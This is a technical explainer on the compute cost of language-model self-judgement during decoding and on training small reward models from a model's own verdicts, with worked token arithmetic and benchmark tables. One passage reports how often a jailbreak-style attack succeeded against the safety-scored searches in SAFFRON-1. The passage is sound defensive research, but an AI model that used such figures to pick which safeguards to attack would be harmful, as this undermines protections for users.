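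For soft selection, a reasonable starting value for β is the amount of noise in the scores. Suppose rewording the judge prompt typically changes the difference between two drafts' scores by 0.3. With β = 0.3, that changes the odds of selecting one draft over the other by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is 20, and the wording of the prompt largely determines which draft is selected. A developer can then try higher and lower values and keep the one that gives the best answers on the labelled questions.

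## What repeated self-judgement costs

To steer an answer, the model has to write drafts that the program then throws away, and it has to judge every draft. With short segments, the judging usually takes far more tokens than the writing. If an answer has m segments and the generator writes n candidates of ℓ tokens for each, the model processes

T = m · n · [ℓ + c · (a + v)]

tokens in total. Here c is the number of judge calls per candidate, which is 2 if the program asks again with the options swapped, a is the number of tokens the judge reads in a call, and v is the number it writes.

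In each call the judge reads the question (q tokens), the judge prompt (j tokens) and the answer so far, including the new segment. The calls therefore get longer as the answer grows, and on average

a = q + j + ℓ(m + 1)/2.

### A worked case

Suppose the question has 200 tokens and the answer has 400, split into eight segments of 50. The generator writes four candidates for each segment. The judge prompt has 150 tokens, and the judge answers with one letter for each of two orderings of the candidates.

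The generator writes 8 × 4 × 50 = 1,600 tokens. The judge reads 400 tokens per call for the first segment and 750 for the last, or 575 on average. There are 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 calls, so it reads 36,800 tokens. The total of 38,400 is 96 times the 400 tokens of a plain answer. (If the count includes the generator's reading of the question in both cases, the factor is about 64.)

| Method | Tokens the generator writes | Tokens the judge reads | Tokens the judge writes | Total, relative to a plain answer |
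|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 400 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best of 4 whole answers | 1,600 | 6,000 | 8 | 19 |
| Best of 4 for each segment | 1,600 | 36,800 | 64 | 96 |
| The same, reusing cached text | 1,600 | 9,600 | 64 | 28 |
| Segments, judge reasons for 300 tokens | 1,600 | 36,800 | 19,264 | 144 |
| The same, reusing cached text | 1,600 | 9,600 | 19,264 | 76 |

Shorter segments increase the number of tokens the judge reads without changing the amount of writing. For a 400-token answer in 16 segments of 25 tokens, the judge reads 72,000 tokens. Judging also grows faster than answer length, because longer answers need more calls and each call is longer. An 800-token answer in 50-token segments needs 99,200 tokens of judging, 2.7 times as many as a 400-token answer in segments of the same size.

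### What a cache saves

Most of those 36,800 tokens are text the model has already read. When a model processes a token, each layer computes two vectors for it, called a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Programs store these vectors in a key-value cache so they don't have to recompute them for each new token. A second text can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs, because a token's vectors depend on everything before it.

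The judge call can therefore reuse the stored vectors only if it starts with the question and the draft exactly as the generator saw them and puts the instruction last. The judge then has to read only the 150 tokens of the instruction in each call, or 64 × 150 = 9,600 tokens in all. Putting the instruction first would change the tokens that precede the draft and make its stored vectors unusable. This saving is specific to self-judgement because only a judge with the same weights as the generator can use the generator's cache.

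The opposite order can take even fewer tokens if the program keeps a second cache for judging. That cache holds the instruction, the question and the segments already accepted, so each call adds only the 50 tokens of the new candidate. Judging then takes about 3,900 tokens, of which 700 are for reading the instruction and question once in each order. This works better here because a segment is shorter than the instruction. For whole answers of 400 tokens, putting the instruction last is better.

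Neither arrangement reduces the number of tokens the judge writes. If the judge reasons for 300 tokens before each of 64 verdicts, it writes 19,200 tokens of reasoning, 48 times the length of the 400-token answer.

### Computation, waiting time and memory

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model with P parameters uses 2P operations per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters uses 16 billion. By this estimate, the plain answer takes 6.4 TFLOP (trillion floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications), and the steered answer without caching takes 614 TFLOP. The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the model uses the stored keys and values. Attention adds a few per cent for texts of this length but much more for texts of many thousands of tokens.

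Reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one, but much less time. When the model reads, the tokens are already there, so the chip can process hundreds of them in one pass. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so every token needs its own pass. In each pass the chip fetches all the weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

The chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle while the model writes, so the model can write several drafts at once in nearly the same time as one. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) timed a 32-billion-parameter model writing long solutions to competition problems on one H100 chip in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. One solution took 273 seconds, four took 288, eight took 448, and 32 took 1,434.

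In the worked case, the program can judge all four candidates at once, so the user waits for 400 tokens written in sequence and eight rounds of judging. With cached text and one-letter verdicts, the judging adds little to the wait, although the model processes 28 times as many tokens. If the judge reasons before each verdict, each round adds 300 tokens written in sequence, so the user waits for 2,800 sequential steps, seven times as many as for a plain answer. These waits assume a chip with spare capacity. On a busy server, the parallel drafts take capacity from other users' requests, and the operator's bill more closely reflects the total computation.

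Self-judgement needs little extra memory for short answers, since the model uses one copy of its weights for both writing and judging. For Llama 3 8B, the caches take about 130 kilobytes per token, or 100 megabytes for a text of 750 tokens, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights. Long solutions need larger caches, and there may be little room for them. A 32-billion-parameter model at the usual 16 bits per weight fills about 65 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving about 15 for everything else, which probably explains why the waiting time in Montgomery and colleagues' test rose so steeply after four solutions.

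### What the first methods cost

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, beam search raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.0 to 80.2 per cent, but it used 27,700 tokens per question instead of about 300, a factor of 92. On StrategyQA, it raised accuracy by 4 points and used 11,600 tokens per question instead of 60. It used so many tokens partly because the generator wrote 16 candidates for every step of every beam.

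Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is a harder baseline to beat than a single answer. The model writes several solutions, and the program returns the most common final answer without using a judge. With 7,400 tokens per question, voting reached 80.4 per cent on GSM8K, slightly better than single-chain beam search with almost four times as many tokens. Beam search with several chains reached 85.5 per cent, but used 550,000 tokens, 74 times as many as voting.

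These ratios somewhat overstate the difference, because Xie and colleagues counted only written tokens for the baselines, but for their own method they also counted the tokens the judge read. The difference in waiting time would be even smaller.

For the equal-budget comparison with Llama-2 13B, they cut the number of candidates per step from 16 to 2:

| Test | Voting | Tokens | Self-judged beam search | Tokens |
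|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8% | 13,900 | 46.1% | 12,600 |
| AQuA | 30.7% | 6,600 | 31.5% | 6,000 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 71.2% | 5,900 | 74.6% | 5,000 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 66.2% | 2,700 | 67.7% | 2,500 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 43.7% | 1,900 | 49.6% | 1,200 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0% | 2,700 | 70.6% | 2,600 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4% | 1,200 | 74.0% | 1,200 |

Self-judgement gave the best results on all five mathematics tests with fewer tokens. So the very high token totals for Codex came largely from generous search settings, and a much smaller search kept a useful part of the gain.

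Li and colleagues measured the overhead of RAIN, the search that can go back, in time instead of tokens. RAIN took 4.36 times as long as plain decoding with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times with LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times with LLaMA-2 70B. They observe that the overhead shrinks as models become safer, presumably because the search can stop early when the first candidates already score well. Having the model generate 500 answers and pick the one it rates highest worked less well and, by their account, takes 500 times as long as plain decoding. RAIN's factor of 4 can't be compared directly with beam search's factor of 92, because the first is a ratio of times and the second a ratio of tokens.

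### Another check or another sample

A developer with computation to spare can have the model check its answers more carefully or write more of them. Singhi and colleagues compared the two at equal budgets. If the model writes S solutions and V verdicts on each, and a verdict is λ times as long as a solution, the cost is

C = S · (1 + λV),

measured in solutions. Eight solutions with four verdicts each, where a verdict is twice as long as a solution, cost as much as 72 solutions. The fair comparison is therefore with a vote over 72 solutions, whereas earlier studies had compared it with a vote over eight.

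This changes the result. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary schools, checking with 32 verdicts per solution matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues included the cost of the verdicts, it needed 8 times as much computation to match voting. Other models showed the same pattern:

| Model and test | Judge | Computation needed to match voting | Largest reported gain over voting | Extra computation for that gain |
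|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained to check | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Trained to check | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Same model, untrained | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA (science) | Same model, untrained | – | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Same model, untrained | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The last three rows show self-judgement in the strict sense. The trained judges learned from checks that GPT-4o wrote with access to the correct solutions. An untrained judge of the same small size needed up to 16 times as much computation to do equally well.

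Voting does better when computation is limited because each extra solution is both a new chance to be right and another vote, while checking only helps to choose among existing solutions. But the benefit of voting eventually levels off. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at about 128 solutions, after which only checking brought further improvement. Checking also helps more on hard problems, where the correct answer is often in the minority. On the hardest MATH problems, it improved on voting by up to 30 per cent in relative terms. On the still harder AIME 2024, it almost doubled voting's success rate but used 256 times the computation.

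Even when checking is worthwhile, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of verdicts on each as the compute budget C increases. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, it is best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each.

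This seems to contradict the Llama-2 results, where self-judgement beat voting at an equal budget. The difference is probably due to the length of the verdicts. Xie and colleagues' judge wrote a single letter, whereas Singhi and colleagues allowed 1,024 or 2,048 tokens per verdict, as long as a solution or twice as long. Xie and colleagues' beam search also used verdicts to drop bad steps early, so it generated less text than voting does for solutions that had already gone wrong.

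A self-judgement can also be too weak to improve on a majority vote, however much compute it uses. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had three small open models write four solutions to each mathematics problem. When the solutions disagreed, a judge looked at the different answers and could overturn the majority. When the solver judged its own answers, accuracy on three benchmarks was 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points lower than with plain voting. When the much larger gpt-oss-120b judged them with the same prompt, accuracy was 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points higher than with plain voting.

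This is because a vote is already good evidence. On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8 per cent of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7 per cent. These are odds of about 3.5 to 1 and 0.11 to 1, so overturning the majority makes sense only if the judge favours the minority answer by a factor of at least about 32. The judge's approval multiplies the odds by t/f, where t and f are the pass rates from the section on testing the judge. When the solvers judged themselves, t/f was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, which is enough to break a tie but not to overrule three votes. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it was 47.5 and 11.8.

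The stronger judge added 44 to 100 per cent to the tokens used for the four solutions. When it could reason freely instead of filling in a fixed form, it added only 21 to 69 per cent and was more accurate. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative of voting over eight solutions. They estimate that it would gain less, because the fourth solution had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points.

More elaborate checking doesn't clearly beat voting either. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites a solution as separate steps, has language models judge each one, and declines to answer if the argument doesn't pass. On 100 GPQA questions, the system wrote 44,761 tokens per question and read 71,628, compared with 5,284 written and 795 read for a single solution. It answered 35 per cent of the questions and got 87.6 per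 cent of those right. Voting over eight solutions used about as many written tokens. When strong agreement was required, voting also answered 35 questions and got 82.9 per cent of them right. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95 per cent interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it could easily be chance.

If tokens read count as much as tokens written, the fair comparison is with voting over 19 solutions instead of eight. Voting over 30 solutions, which took 1.57 times the checking system's total tokens, answered 41 per cent of the questions and got 92.7 per cent of those right.

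Checking is more likely to help when a model often finds the right answer but its samples seldom agree on it. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, published in 2026, reports this for Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Its trained verifier cut the share of wrong selections from 24.7 per cent with voting to 3.1 per cent on the same samples. The verifier added nothing where the majority was already right, and it did slightly worse than voting on GSM8K.

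The amount of computation also depends on how a program distributes its checks. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied how often a small reward model scored the steps of a solution. With a strong mathematics model as generator, scoring every third step gave about 88 per cent on MATH-500, while scoring every step gave 87.5 per cent and took roughly four times the computation. A weaker general-purpose model did best on the same test when the reward model scored every step. The right number of drafts and checks also varies by question. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) found that adjusting both during the search reduced computation by a factor of 2.9 on mathematics and 5.5 on programming compared with the best fixed numbers, though their final check was an answer key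 or a set of tests rather than a model's judgement.

These comparisons mostly involve questions with short, definite answers, and none of them tested the strongest models of 2026. Voting isn't an option for text like an explanation of why bread goes stale, because there is no final answer to count. For such text, the practical alternative to more judging is to write a larger number of complete drafts and judge each one once, at the end.

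### When a small scorer is cheap

Montgomery and colleagues compared a reasoning judge with a scorer of 1.5 billion parameters that reads a solution and outputs one number. Writing 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10^16 operations. Having the judge give one reasoned verdict on each took another 3.1 × 10^16, while the small scorer added only 2 per cent to the computation. The difference in time was even larger, because the scorer generates no text. It rated all 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds, while two reasoned verdicts on each took 3,424 seconds. Selecting by the scorer alone worked less well than voting, but adding up its scores for each final answer beat voting on all four tests.

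Even a small scorer can use a lot of computation if the program calls it too often. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 1-billion-parameter safety scorer and tested them against an attack designed to make the generator comply with harmful requests. With about 90 TFLOP of computation, the attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time against best-of-N, 70 per cent against a form of beam search and 80 per cent against tree search. Best-of-N calls the scorer once per answer, while the searches call it for every candidate along the way.

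When Qiu and colleagues raised the number of continuations explored at each point from 2 to 4, the attack's success rate fell from 78.1 to 56.2 per cent, but computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. The wider search was still less safe than best-of-N had been with 90 TFLOP. Looking two steps further ahead in tree search lowered the success rate only from 90.6 to 87.5 per cent. All of these rates are multiples of 1/32, so the test probably had 32 questions, and the last difference would be a single question.

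Part of the disadvantage may come from rereading the same text. Qiu and colleagues present a cache shared between the branches of the search as part of their method, and the ordinary searches seem to have run without it. In the worked case, if a scorer one eighth the size of the generator rates four candidates for every token of the 400-token answer, it reads about 640,000 tokens without a cache. That takes as much computation as processing 80,000 tokens with the generator, or 200 times the plain answer. With a cache, the scorer reads the question once and then one new token per candidate at each step, and the whole answer takes about 1.6 times the computation of the plain one.

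The same arithmetic applies to a student reward model of that size in the original case, with eight segments and four candidates per segment. The student needs no judge prompt and no second call with the options swapped. Even without a cache, it reads only 13,600 tokens, which take as much compute as 1,700 of the generator's, and total compute falls from 96 times that of the plain answer to about 8 times. With its own cache, the total is about 4.6 times. Writing the four candidates for each segment accounts for 4 times, and no scorer can reduce that part.

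## How to train a small reward model on the self-judgements

A student reward model only has to match the judge's rankings on one generator's drafts, so a developer can fit it to exactly those texts. The steps, in order, are to choose prompts, sample answers and prefixes, score them with the judge, remove unstable verdicts, train the student, test it on new questions, and repeat part of the cycle when the drafts change.

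### Collecting the texts and their scores

The prompts should be similar to the questions users will ask. The developer should set some aside for testing, perhaps a fifth, before sampling any answers. Splitting the answers later, instead of the questions, would put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. The reward model could then pass the test by memorizing which conclusion the judge had rated highly.

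The training texts should come from the same generator and search that the student will later be used with. Researchers call such texts on-policy data. If the program keeps the best of four candidates for each segment, the prefix for the fourth segment contains three segments selected this way. Ordinary sampling would produce three such segments in a row about once in 64 answers, so a student's training data would include few prefixes like those in the search if it came from ordinary answers. The simplest remedy is to run the search with the judge and log every scored candidate, including those it drops. In the previous section's example, with eight segments and four candidates for each, 5,000 questions produce 160,000 scored texts.

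Collecting the self-judgements takes a lot of computation. Even with cached text, 5,000 judged answers take about as much as 140,000 plain ones. Training a student one eighth the size of the generator on the log takes as much as about 64,000 more plain answers, assuming that a training pass takes three times the computation of a reading pass. Each time the student replaces the judge, it saves the equivalent of about 24 plain answers, so after roughly 9,000 answers it has saved as much computation as collection and training used. If the judged answers went to real users anyway, only the training counts, and the student saves that much in fewer than 3,000 answers.

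The program should store the judge's probabilities along with its verdicts. You can convert a probability such as .55 to a plain preference later, but you can't recover it from the verdict "X" alone.

A verdict is unstable if it changes when the developer asks in a different way. Suppose the judge gives draft X a .56 probability of being the better of two drafts under one wording of the judge prompt and .54 under another. The drafts are close, and the average is a good label. If the two figures are .90 and .20, the average is again .55, but the judge applied a different standard under each wording, and the developer should drop the pair. Close pairs with stable verdicts should stay in the training data, because drafts from one generator are usually close and the student has to choose among them.

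Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, filtered much more strictly. They trained a reward model on a large model's evaluation of its own answers, but used a vote because they considered direct verdicts unreliable. The large model, for example Llama 3 70B, answered each question 20 times at temperatures from 0 to 0.3. If more than 70 per cent of the answers agreed, the shared result became the label, and every answer that reached it was treated as correct. All other questions were left out of the reward model's training data. With the weaker Llama 3 8B, nearly half the questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of professional knowledge, failed the filter. At such low temperatures a model mostly repeats itself, and the five answers at temperature 0 should be practically identical. Passing the filter therefore shows that the model is certain, but it is weaker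 evidence of correctness than it appears. The method also works only for questions with a short final answer, because the answers have to be matched and counted.

The researchers then used the reward model to score answers by a much smaller language model, and trained the small model with those scores. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the small model got 61.41 per cent right without a reward model, 62.85 per cent with one trained only on the large model's answers, and 64.06 per cent with one trained mainly on the small model's own answers. This weakly favours training the reward model on on-policy data, meaning answers from the language model it will score. The difference between the last two results is only 16 problems out of 1,319, and the two reward models also had different loss functions.

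### Choosing the target and the loss

Suppose the judge compares two opening sentences about stale bread in both orders and gives X an average probability of .55 of being the better one. Asked to rate them singly, it gives expected ratings of 7.6 for X and 7.4 for Y. Let d = r(X) − r(Y) be the difference between the student's own scores. The developer can turn the judgement into three different targets:

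| Target | Loss | Loss at d = 0 | Loss at d = 0.2 | Loss at d = 2 | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard preference: X wins | −log σ(d) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.13 | no finite d |
| Soft label: q = .55 | −q·log σ(d) − (1 − q)·log σ(−d) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 1.03 | d = 0.2 |
| Score margin: m = 7.6 − 7.4 | (d − m)² | 0.04 | 0 | 3.24 | d = 0.2 |

The Bradley–Terry loss has gradient σ(d) − 1 with respect to d, the student's score for X minus its score for the other response. This gradient never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. At d = 2 the student gives X a probability of .88, and raising d further still lowers the loss. With a soft label, the loss is cross-entropy against q, the judge's probability that X is better, and the gradient is σ(d) − q. This is zero when the student's probability equals the judge's. If q = .55, that happens at d = log(.55/.45) ≈ 0.2.

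With hard labels, a pair at 55 per cent and a pair at 99 per cent both have a gradient of size 0.5 at the start of training, when d = 0. With soft labels the sizes are 0.05 and 0.49, so the doubtful pair has about a tenth of the influence of the other. If the judge is calibrated, Y is the better text in 45 of every 100 pairs at 55 per cent, yet with hard labels X is labelled the winner in all 100. The student is then trained to fit 100 wins for X, and where real differences are this slight, it may well learn an irrelevant feature such as length.

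Sampling the label at random, so that X wins 55% of the time, would remove this bias but add noise. A sampled label has a standard deviation of about 0.5, ten times the 0.05 by which the judge's probability exceeds one half. It would therefore take about 100 similar pairs for the preference to begin to be distinguishable from chance, whereas storing the probability records the preference with a single pair.

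Regression on the margin suits a judge that rates each text separately. It preserves the difference between a gap of three points and a gap of six, whereas a comparison might return a probability near 1 for both. But it penalizes errors only by their size, so predicting 5 for a true gap of 6 counts as much as predicting −0.8 for a true gap of 0.2, even though only the second error changes which draft wins.

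The student could also learn each rating directly, with the loss (r(X) − 7.6)². Its scores would then have an absolute meaning, which is necessary for setting a threshold. But ratings may vary more between questions than between drafts of one question, so a student could get a low loss by learning which questions are easy and still rank drafts badly. Training on the margin between two drafts of the same question avoids this because the question's difficulty cancels out.

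*RM-Distiller* found that margin regression beat hard labels on RewardBench by 2.4 and 3.9 points with two different judges, while soft labels beat them by 1.3 and 0.7. The paper computed its soft labels by applying the function σ to rating differences, so they depend on an arbitrary scale. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about soft labels taken from the judge's own probabilities. For a judge that compares drafts, cross-entropy on those probabilities is the natural choice.

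### Labelling unfinished answers

A student that will score segments also needs labels for prefixes. The method that takes the least compute copies an answer's final score to all its prefixes. The student then learns to predict the average outcome for texts like those in its training data, which is the right value if those texts came from the search that will be used. But a long prefix rarely occurs in more than one text, so a good opening followed by a blunder gets a low score, and this error averages out only over many similar openings.

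Copying back preferences adds a bias that more data of the same kind will not remove. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* proves this with four answers. Opening P leads to the best answer but also to two bad ones, and opening Q leads to a middling one. The data contain three comparisons, in which the best answer beats the middling one and the middling one beats each of the bad ones. Copied back to the openings, this makes one win for P and two for Q, so the student learns

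σ(V(P) − V(Q)) = 1/3,

and ranks P below Q by log 2, or 0.69. With only one of the bad answers in the data, P and Q would tie. The ranking therefore depends on which comparisons the developer happened to collect.

Alternatively, the judge can score every prefix directly. The student then learns to predict the scores the judge would have given during the search, including its errors on unfinished text. If the judge gives openings low scores because they have not explained anything yet, the student will learn to favour drafts that state their conclusion first. Qiu and colleagues labelled prefixes this way for SAFFRON-1, with a 1-billion-parameter safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, as the teacher. They computed 4 million scores before training. A 70-billion-parameter generator would need about 70 times as much computation per token, and it would have to read a judge prompt for each label.

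The third method has the generator complete each prefix several times and averages the judge's scores for the completions. In the earlier example, a prefix led to a rating of 5 with probability .6 and a rating of 2 otherwise. A single rating has a standard deviation of 1.47, so the average of eight typically misses the true value by about 0.5. Generating eight completions for each of the seven unfinished prefixes in a 400-token answer takes about 11,200 tokens, 28 times the length of the answer, not counting the tokens used for judging.

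*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* objects that this average depends on how likely the generator is to produce each answer. In its example, one opening leads equally often to an answer scoring 6 and an answer scoring −6, for an average of 0, while another always leads to an answer scoring 4. The second opening has the higher average, although only the first can lead to the best answer.

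The right value for a prefix depends on how the program finishes the answer. The second opening is better if the program samples one ending, but if it samples three and keeps the best, the first opening has a value of 4.5 and is better. The average is therefore a sound label as long as the completions come from the same search that will finish the answer, including its selection step.

The paper's own method, called FaRMA, aims for the score of the best possible ending, as mentioned earlier. It trains V to satisfy

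V(prefix) = max over next tokens of V(prefix + token),

alternating between this condition, on prefixes of preferred answers, and the Bradley–Terry loss on complete answers. The paper proves that such a V never ranks the opening of the best answer below any other, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. With a real student, the maximum is taken over tens of thousands of estimated scores and will tend to land on one that is too high. It also gives full credit for endings that the generator would almost never write.

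A developer who has logged a judged search can compare two of these methods without any new labels, because the log contains the judge's score for every prefix and every finished answer. The developer can train one student on the prefix scores and another on the answer scores, then steer the language model with each on the same test questions to see which works better.

### Three designs for the scorer

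A cross-encoder reads the question and answer together as one text, and its representation of each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. This suits scoring finished answers, because the model can use the ending to interpret an early sentence. But one new token can change the representation of every earlier one, so the model has to reread the whole text whenever the answer grows.

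A left-to-right model computes each token's representation only from earlier tokens, so the program can cache it as the answer grows. For the eight segments with four candidates each, the student then reads 1,800 tokens instead of 13,600. Such a model also produces a prediction at every position in a single pass, which makes training on prefixes cheap. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* trained its scorer with

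loss = [1·(r₁ − s)² + 2·(r₂ − s)² + … + l·(r_l − s)²] / (1 + 2 + … + l),

where r_t is the prediction after t tokens, s the score of the whole text and l its length. In a text of four tokens the weights are .1, .2, .3 and .4. If s is 1 and the predictions are .5, .5, .8 and .9, the loss is 0.091. In a text of 400 tokens, the second half carries three quarters of the weight, which makes sense because early prefixes say less about the final score.

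In that 2023 work, scoring with GPT-2 Small added about 3 per cent to the computation of decoding with LLaMA 65B. When the generator was GPT-2 Large, only about six times the scorer's size, total computation was 3.4 times that of plain decoding. The increase differs because the scorer still needs a separate input for each candidate token.

The third design removes that requirement. Instead of reading a prefix with one candidate token attached and returning one number, the model reads only the prefix and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* gives a simple version, RAD-Q:

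score(token) = h·w + h·(W e),

where h is the model's list of d numbers describing the prefix, e is a similar list for the token, and w and W are learned. The first term scores the prefix, and the second says how much the token would change that score.

This form limits what the model can express. In a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each token, every row has to be a mixture of the same d patterns. A rule that allows each surname only after one particular first name can require as many patterns as there are names. For toxicity and sentiment, the paper found that fewer than 256 patterns could fit the training data with a small error. The limit could matter more for correctness, because the prefix almost entirely determines whether a number is right but has little effect on whether a word is rude.

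Most of the scores also have little training data behind them, because a training text contains only one next token after each prefix. The student has to infer the effect of all the others. SAFFRON-1 rules out tokens that never occur in its training texts, which can exclude words in other languages. RAD-Q instead trains the second term towards zero for randomly chosen tokens, so an unfamiliar token gets about the same score as the prefix alone and the choice is left to the generator's own probabilities. Neither method fully handles a token that is common in general but new after a particular kind of prefix. The student also has to use the generator's vocabulary, or its scores will not match the candidate tokens.

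RAD-Q did slightly better when it learned from the slower RAD model than from the original labels. A likely reason is that the same short prefix occurs in texts with different final scores, and the slower model has already averaged those scores into one target. A developer could do the same with self-judgements by training a slower scorer on the log, then using it to label as many tokens as the fast scorer needs.

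This design makes FaRMA much faster than methods that score each candidate token separately. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* tested it by steering a 1-billion-parameter generator on summaries of Reddit posts. FaRMA made 53 reward-model calls per summary, while three methods that score tokens separately made between 584 and 603. Generating a hundred summaries took 5 minutes with FaRMA, about 30 with the other three methods, and 2 without steering. FaRMA's summaries averaged 2.05 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.15 to 1.56 for the other three, with standard errors below 0.2. In a second test, on dialogue, a scorer half the generator's size reached 1.41, compared with 1.80 for a full-sized scorer and 1.18 without steering. This test used only 50 dialogues, so the smaller scorer's gain over no steering could be chance.

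A left-to-right model is usually enough for steering by sentences or reasoning steps, since there are only a few dozen candidates per answer. A model that scores every possible next token in one call is worth using when the program reweights single tokens, and a cross-encoder is worth using when the program only ranks finished answers.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Two independently written answers differ in length, layout and tone as well as quality, and a student can learn to rely on those differences instead of quality. *RM-Distiller* reduces this problem with the minimal rewrites mentioned earlier. The teacher picks the worse of two answers and writes an answer of its own, then explains why the worse one falls short and corrects it. In the paper's example, the question is how to get the last element of a Python list. The correction changes L[0] to L[-1] and leaves the rest of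 the sentence identical, so the student can only tell the two answers apart by the index.

The teacher often gives such similar texts the same score. *RM-Distiller* therefore shows the teacher its earlier rating of the rejected answer, the explanation and the correction, then has it rate the corrected answer on the same scale. This produces clearer margins but probably also inflates them, because the teacher is grading an improvement it has just made. The method adds an edited pair to the original pairs only if its margin exceeds 3 points out of 10.

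The student, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, learns the margins by regression. A model trained only to output scores can lose some of its general knowledge of language, so *RM-Distiller* also keeps training it to write. The total loss is

(1 − α − β)·(d − m)² + α·(−log P_student(teacher's answer)) + β·KL(teacher ‖ student),

with the last two terms averaged over the tokens of the teacher's answer. The first of them rewards the student for finding that answer likely, and the second for matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The best setting was α = β = 0.2. If the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, or its vocabulary differs from the student's, β has to be zero. With 10,000 prompts, training took about three hours of computing time on one A800 chip, and each of the three additions improved accuracy on the benchmarks.

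The teachers were GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, and four other models wrote the first drafts, so this is not self-judgement. One generator could fill all the roles, but its edits would then reflect its own mistakes. For example, a model that believes the fridge dries bread out might "correct" the starch explanation, and the student would learn that error from a pair that differs in nothing else. Edited pairs are also not on-policy data, so they should supplement the logged drafts rather than replace them.

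### Distilling a group of judges

Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a student on the combined scores of many verifiers. In their system, called Weaver, Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers to each question, and 33 verifiers score them. The verifiers are reward models and language-model judges with up to 72 billion parameters each. Here too, the teacher is a group of models rather than the generator judging its own answers.

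Weaver turns each score into an acceptance or a rejection and weights the verifiers by their estimated pass rates, t for good answers and f for bad ones. It estimates these rates from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, the share of answers that both accept is

p·t₁·t₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂,

where p is the share of good answers. Every pair of verifiers gives an equation of this kind, and the program looks for rates that fit them all. A few labelled questions supply p. The result is a probability that each answer is correct, which serves as the student's soft label.

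One generator with several judge prompts could not simply replace the 33 verifiers, because it repeats its mistakes however the prompt is worded, which makes its errors far from independent. Short programs could supply votes with different errors. For example, the generator might write a program that checks whether every figure in a summary appears in the source, and the program could then label any number of drafts with very little compute. But such a program can only check what can be stated as a rule, so it could not check whether the starch explanation is true.

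Weaver's student is a cross-encoder with 396 million parameters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained it on different shares of the data:

| Test | First answer, no selection | Student, 5% of data | Student, 20% | Student, 80% | All verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.9% | 42.6% | 52.7% | 71.8% | 73.2% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
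| MMLU-Pro | 69.9% | 69.2% | 76.8% | 87.8% | 90.2% |

With 80 per cent of the data, the student reached about 98 per cent of the full group's accuracy. This makes the student look better than it is, because taking the first answer already reaches 59 to 87 per cent of the group's accuracy. The student kept 85 to 95 per cent of the group's improvement over the first answer, which is still a lot for a model less than a hundredth the size of the largest verifiers. With 5 per cent of the data, it was hardly better than no selection.

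The test may also have been easier than it sounds, because the 20 per cent of data held out for testing may have contained new answers to the training questions rather than new questions. The GPQA result suggests this. A model of this size is unlikely to have learned enough graduate-level science to pick a right answer to 71.8 per cent of new questions, when the 70-billion-parameter generator gets 42.9 per cent right on its first attempt. It could much more easily have memorised which of four options the verifiers favoured. The 98 per cent result may therefore not hold on new questions, and a developer would need to test whether it does.

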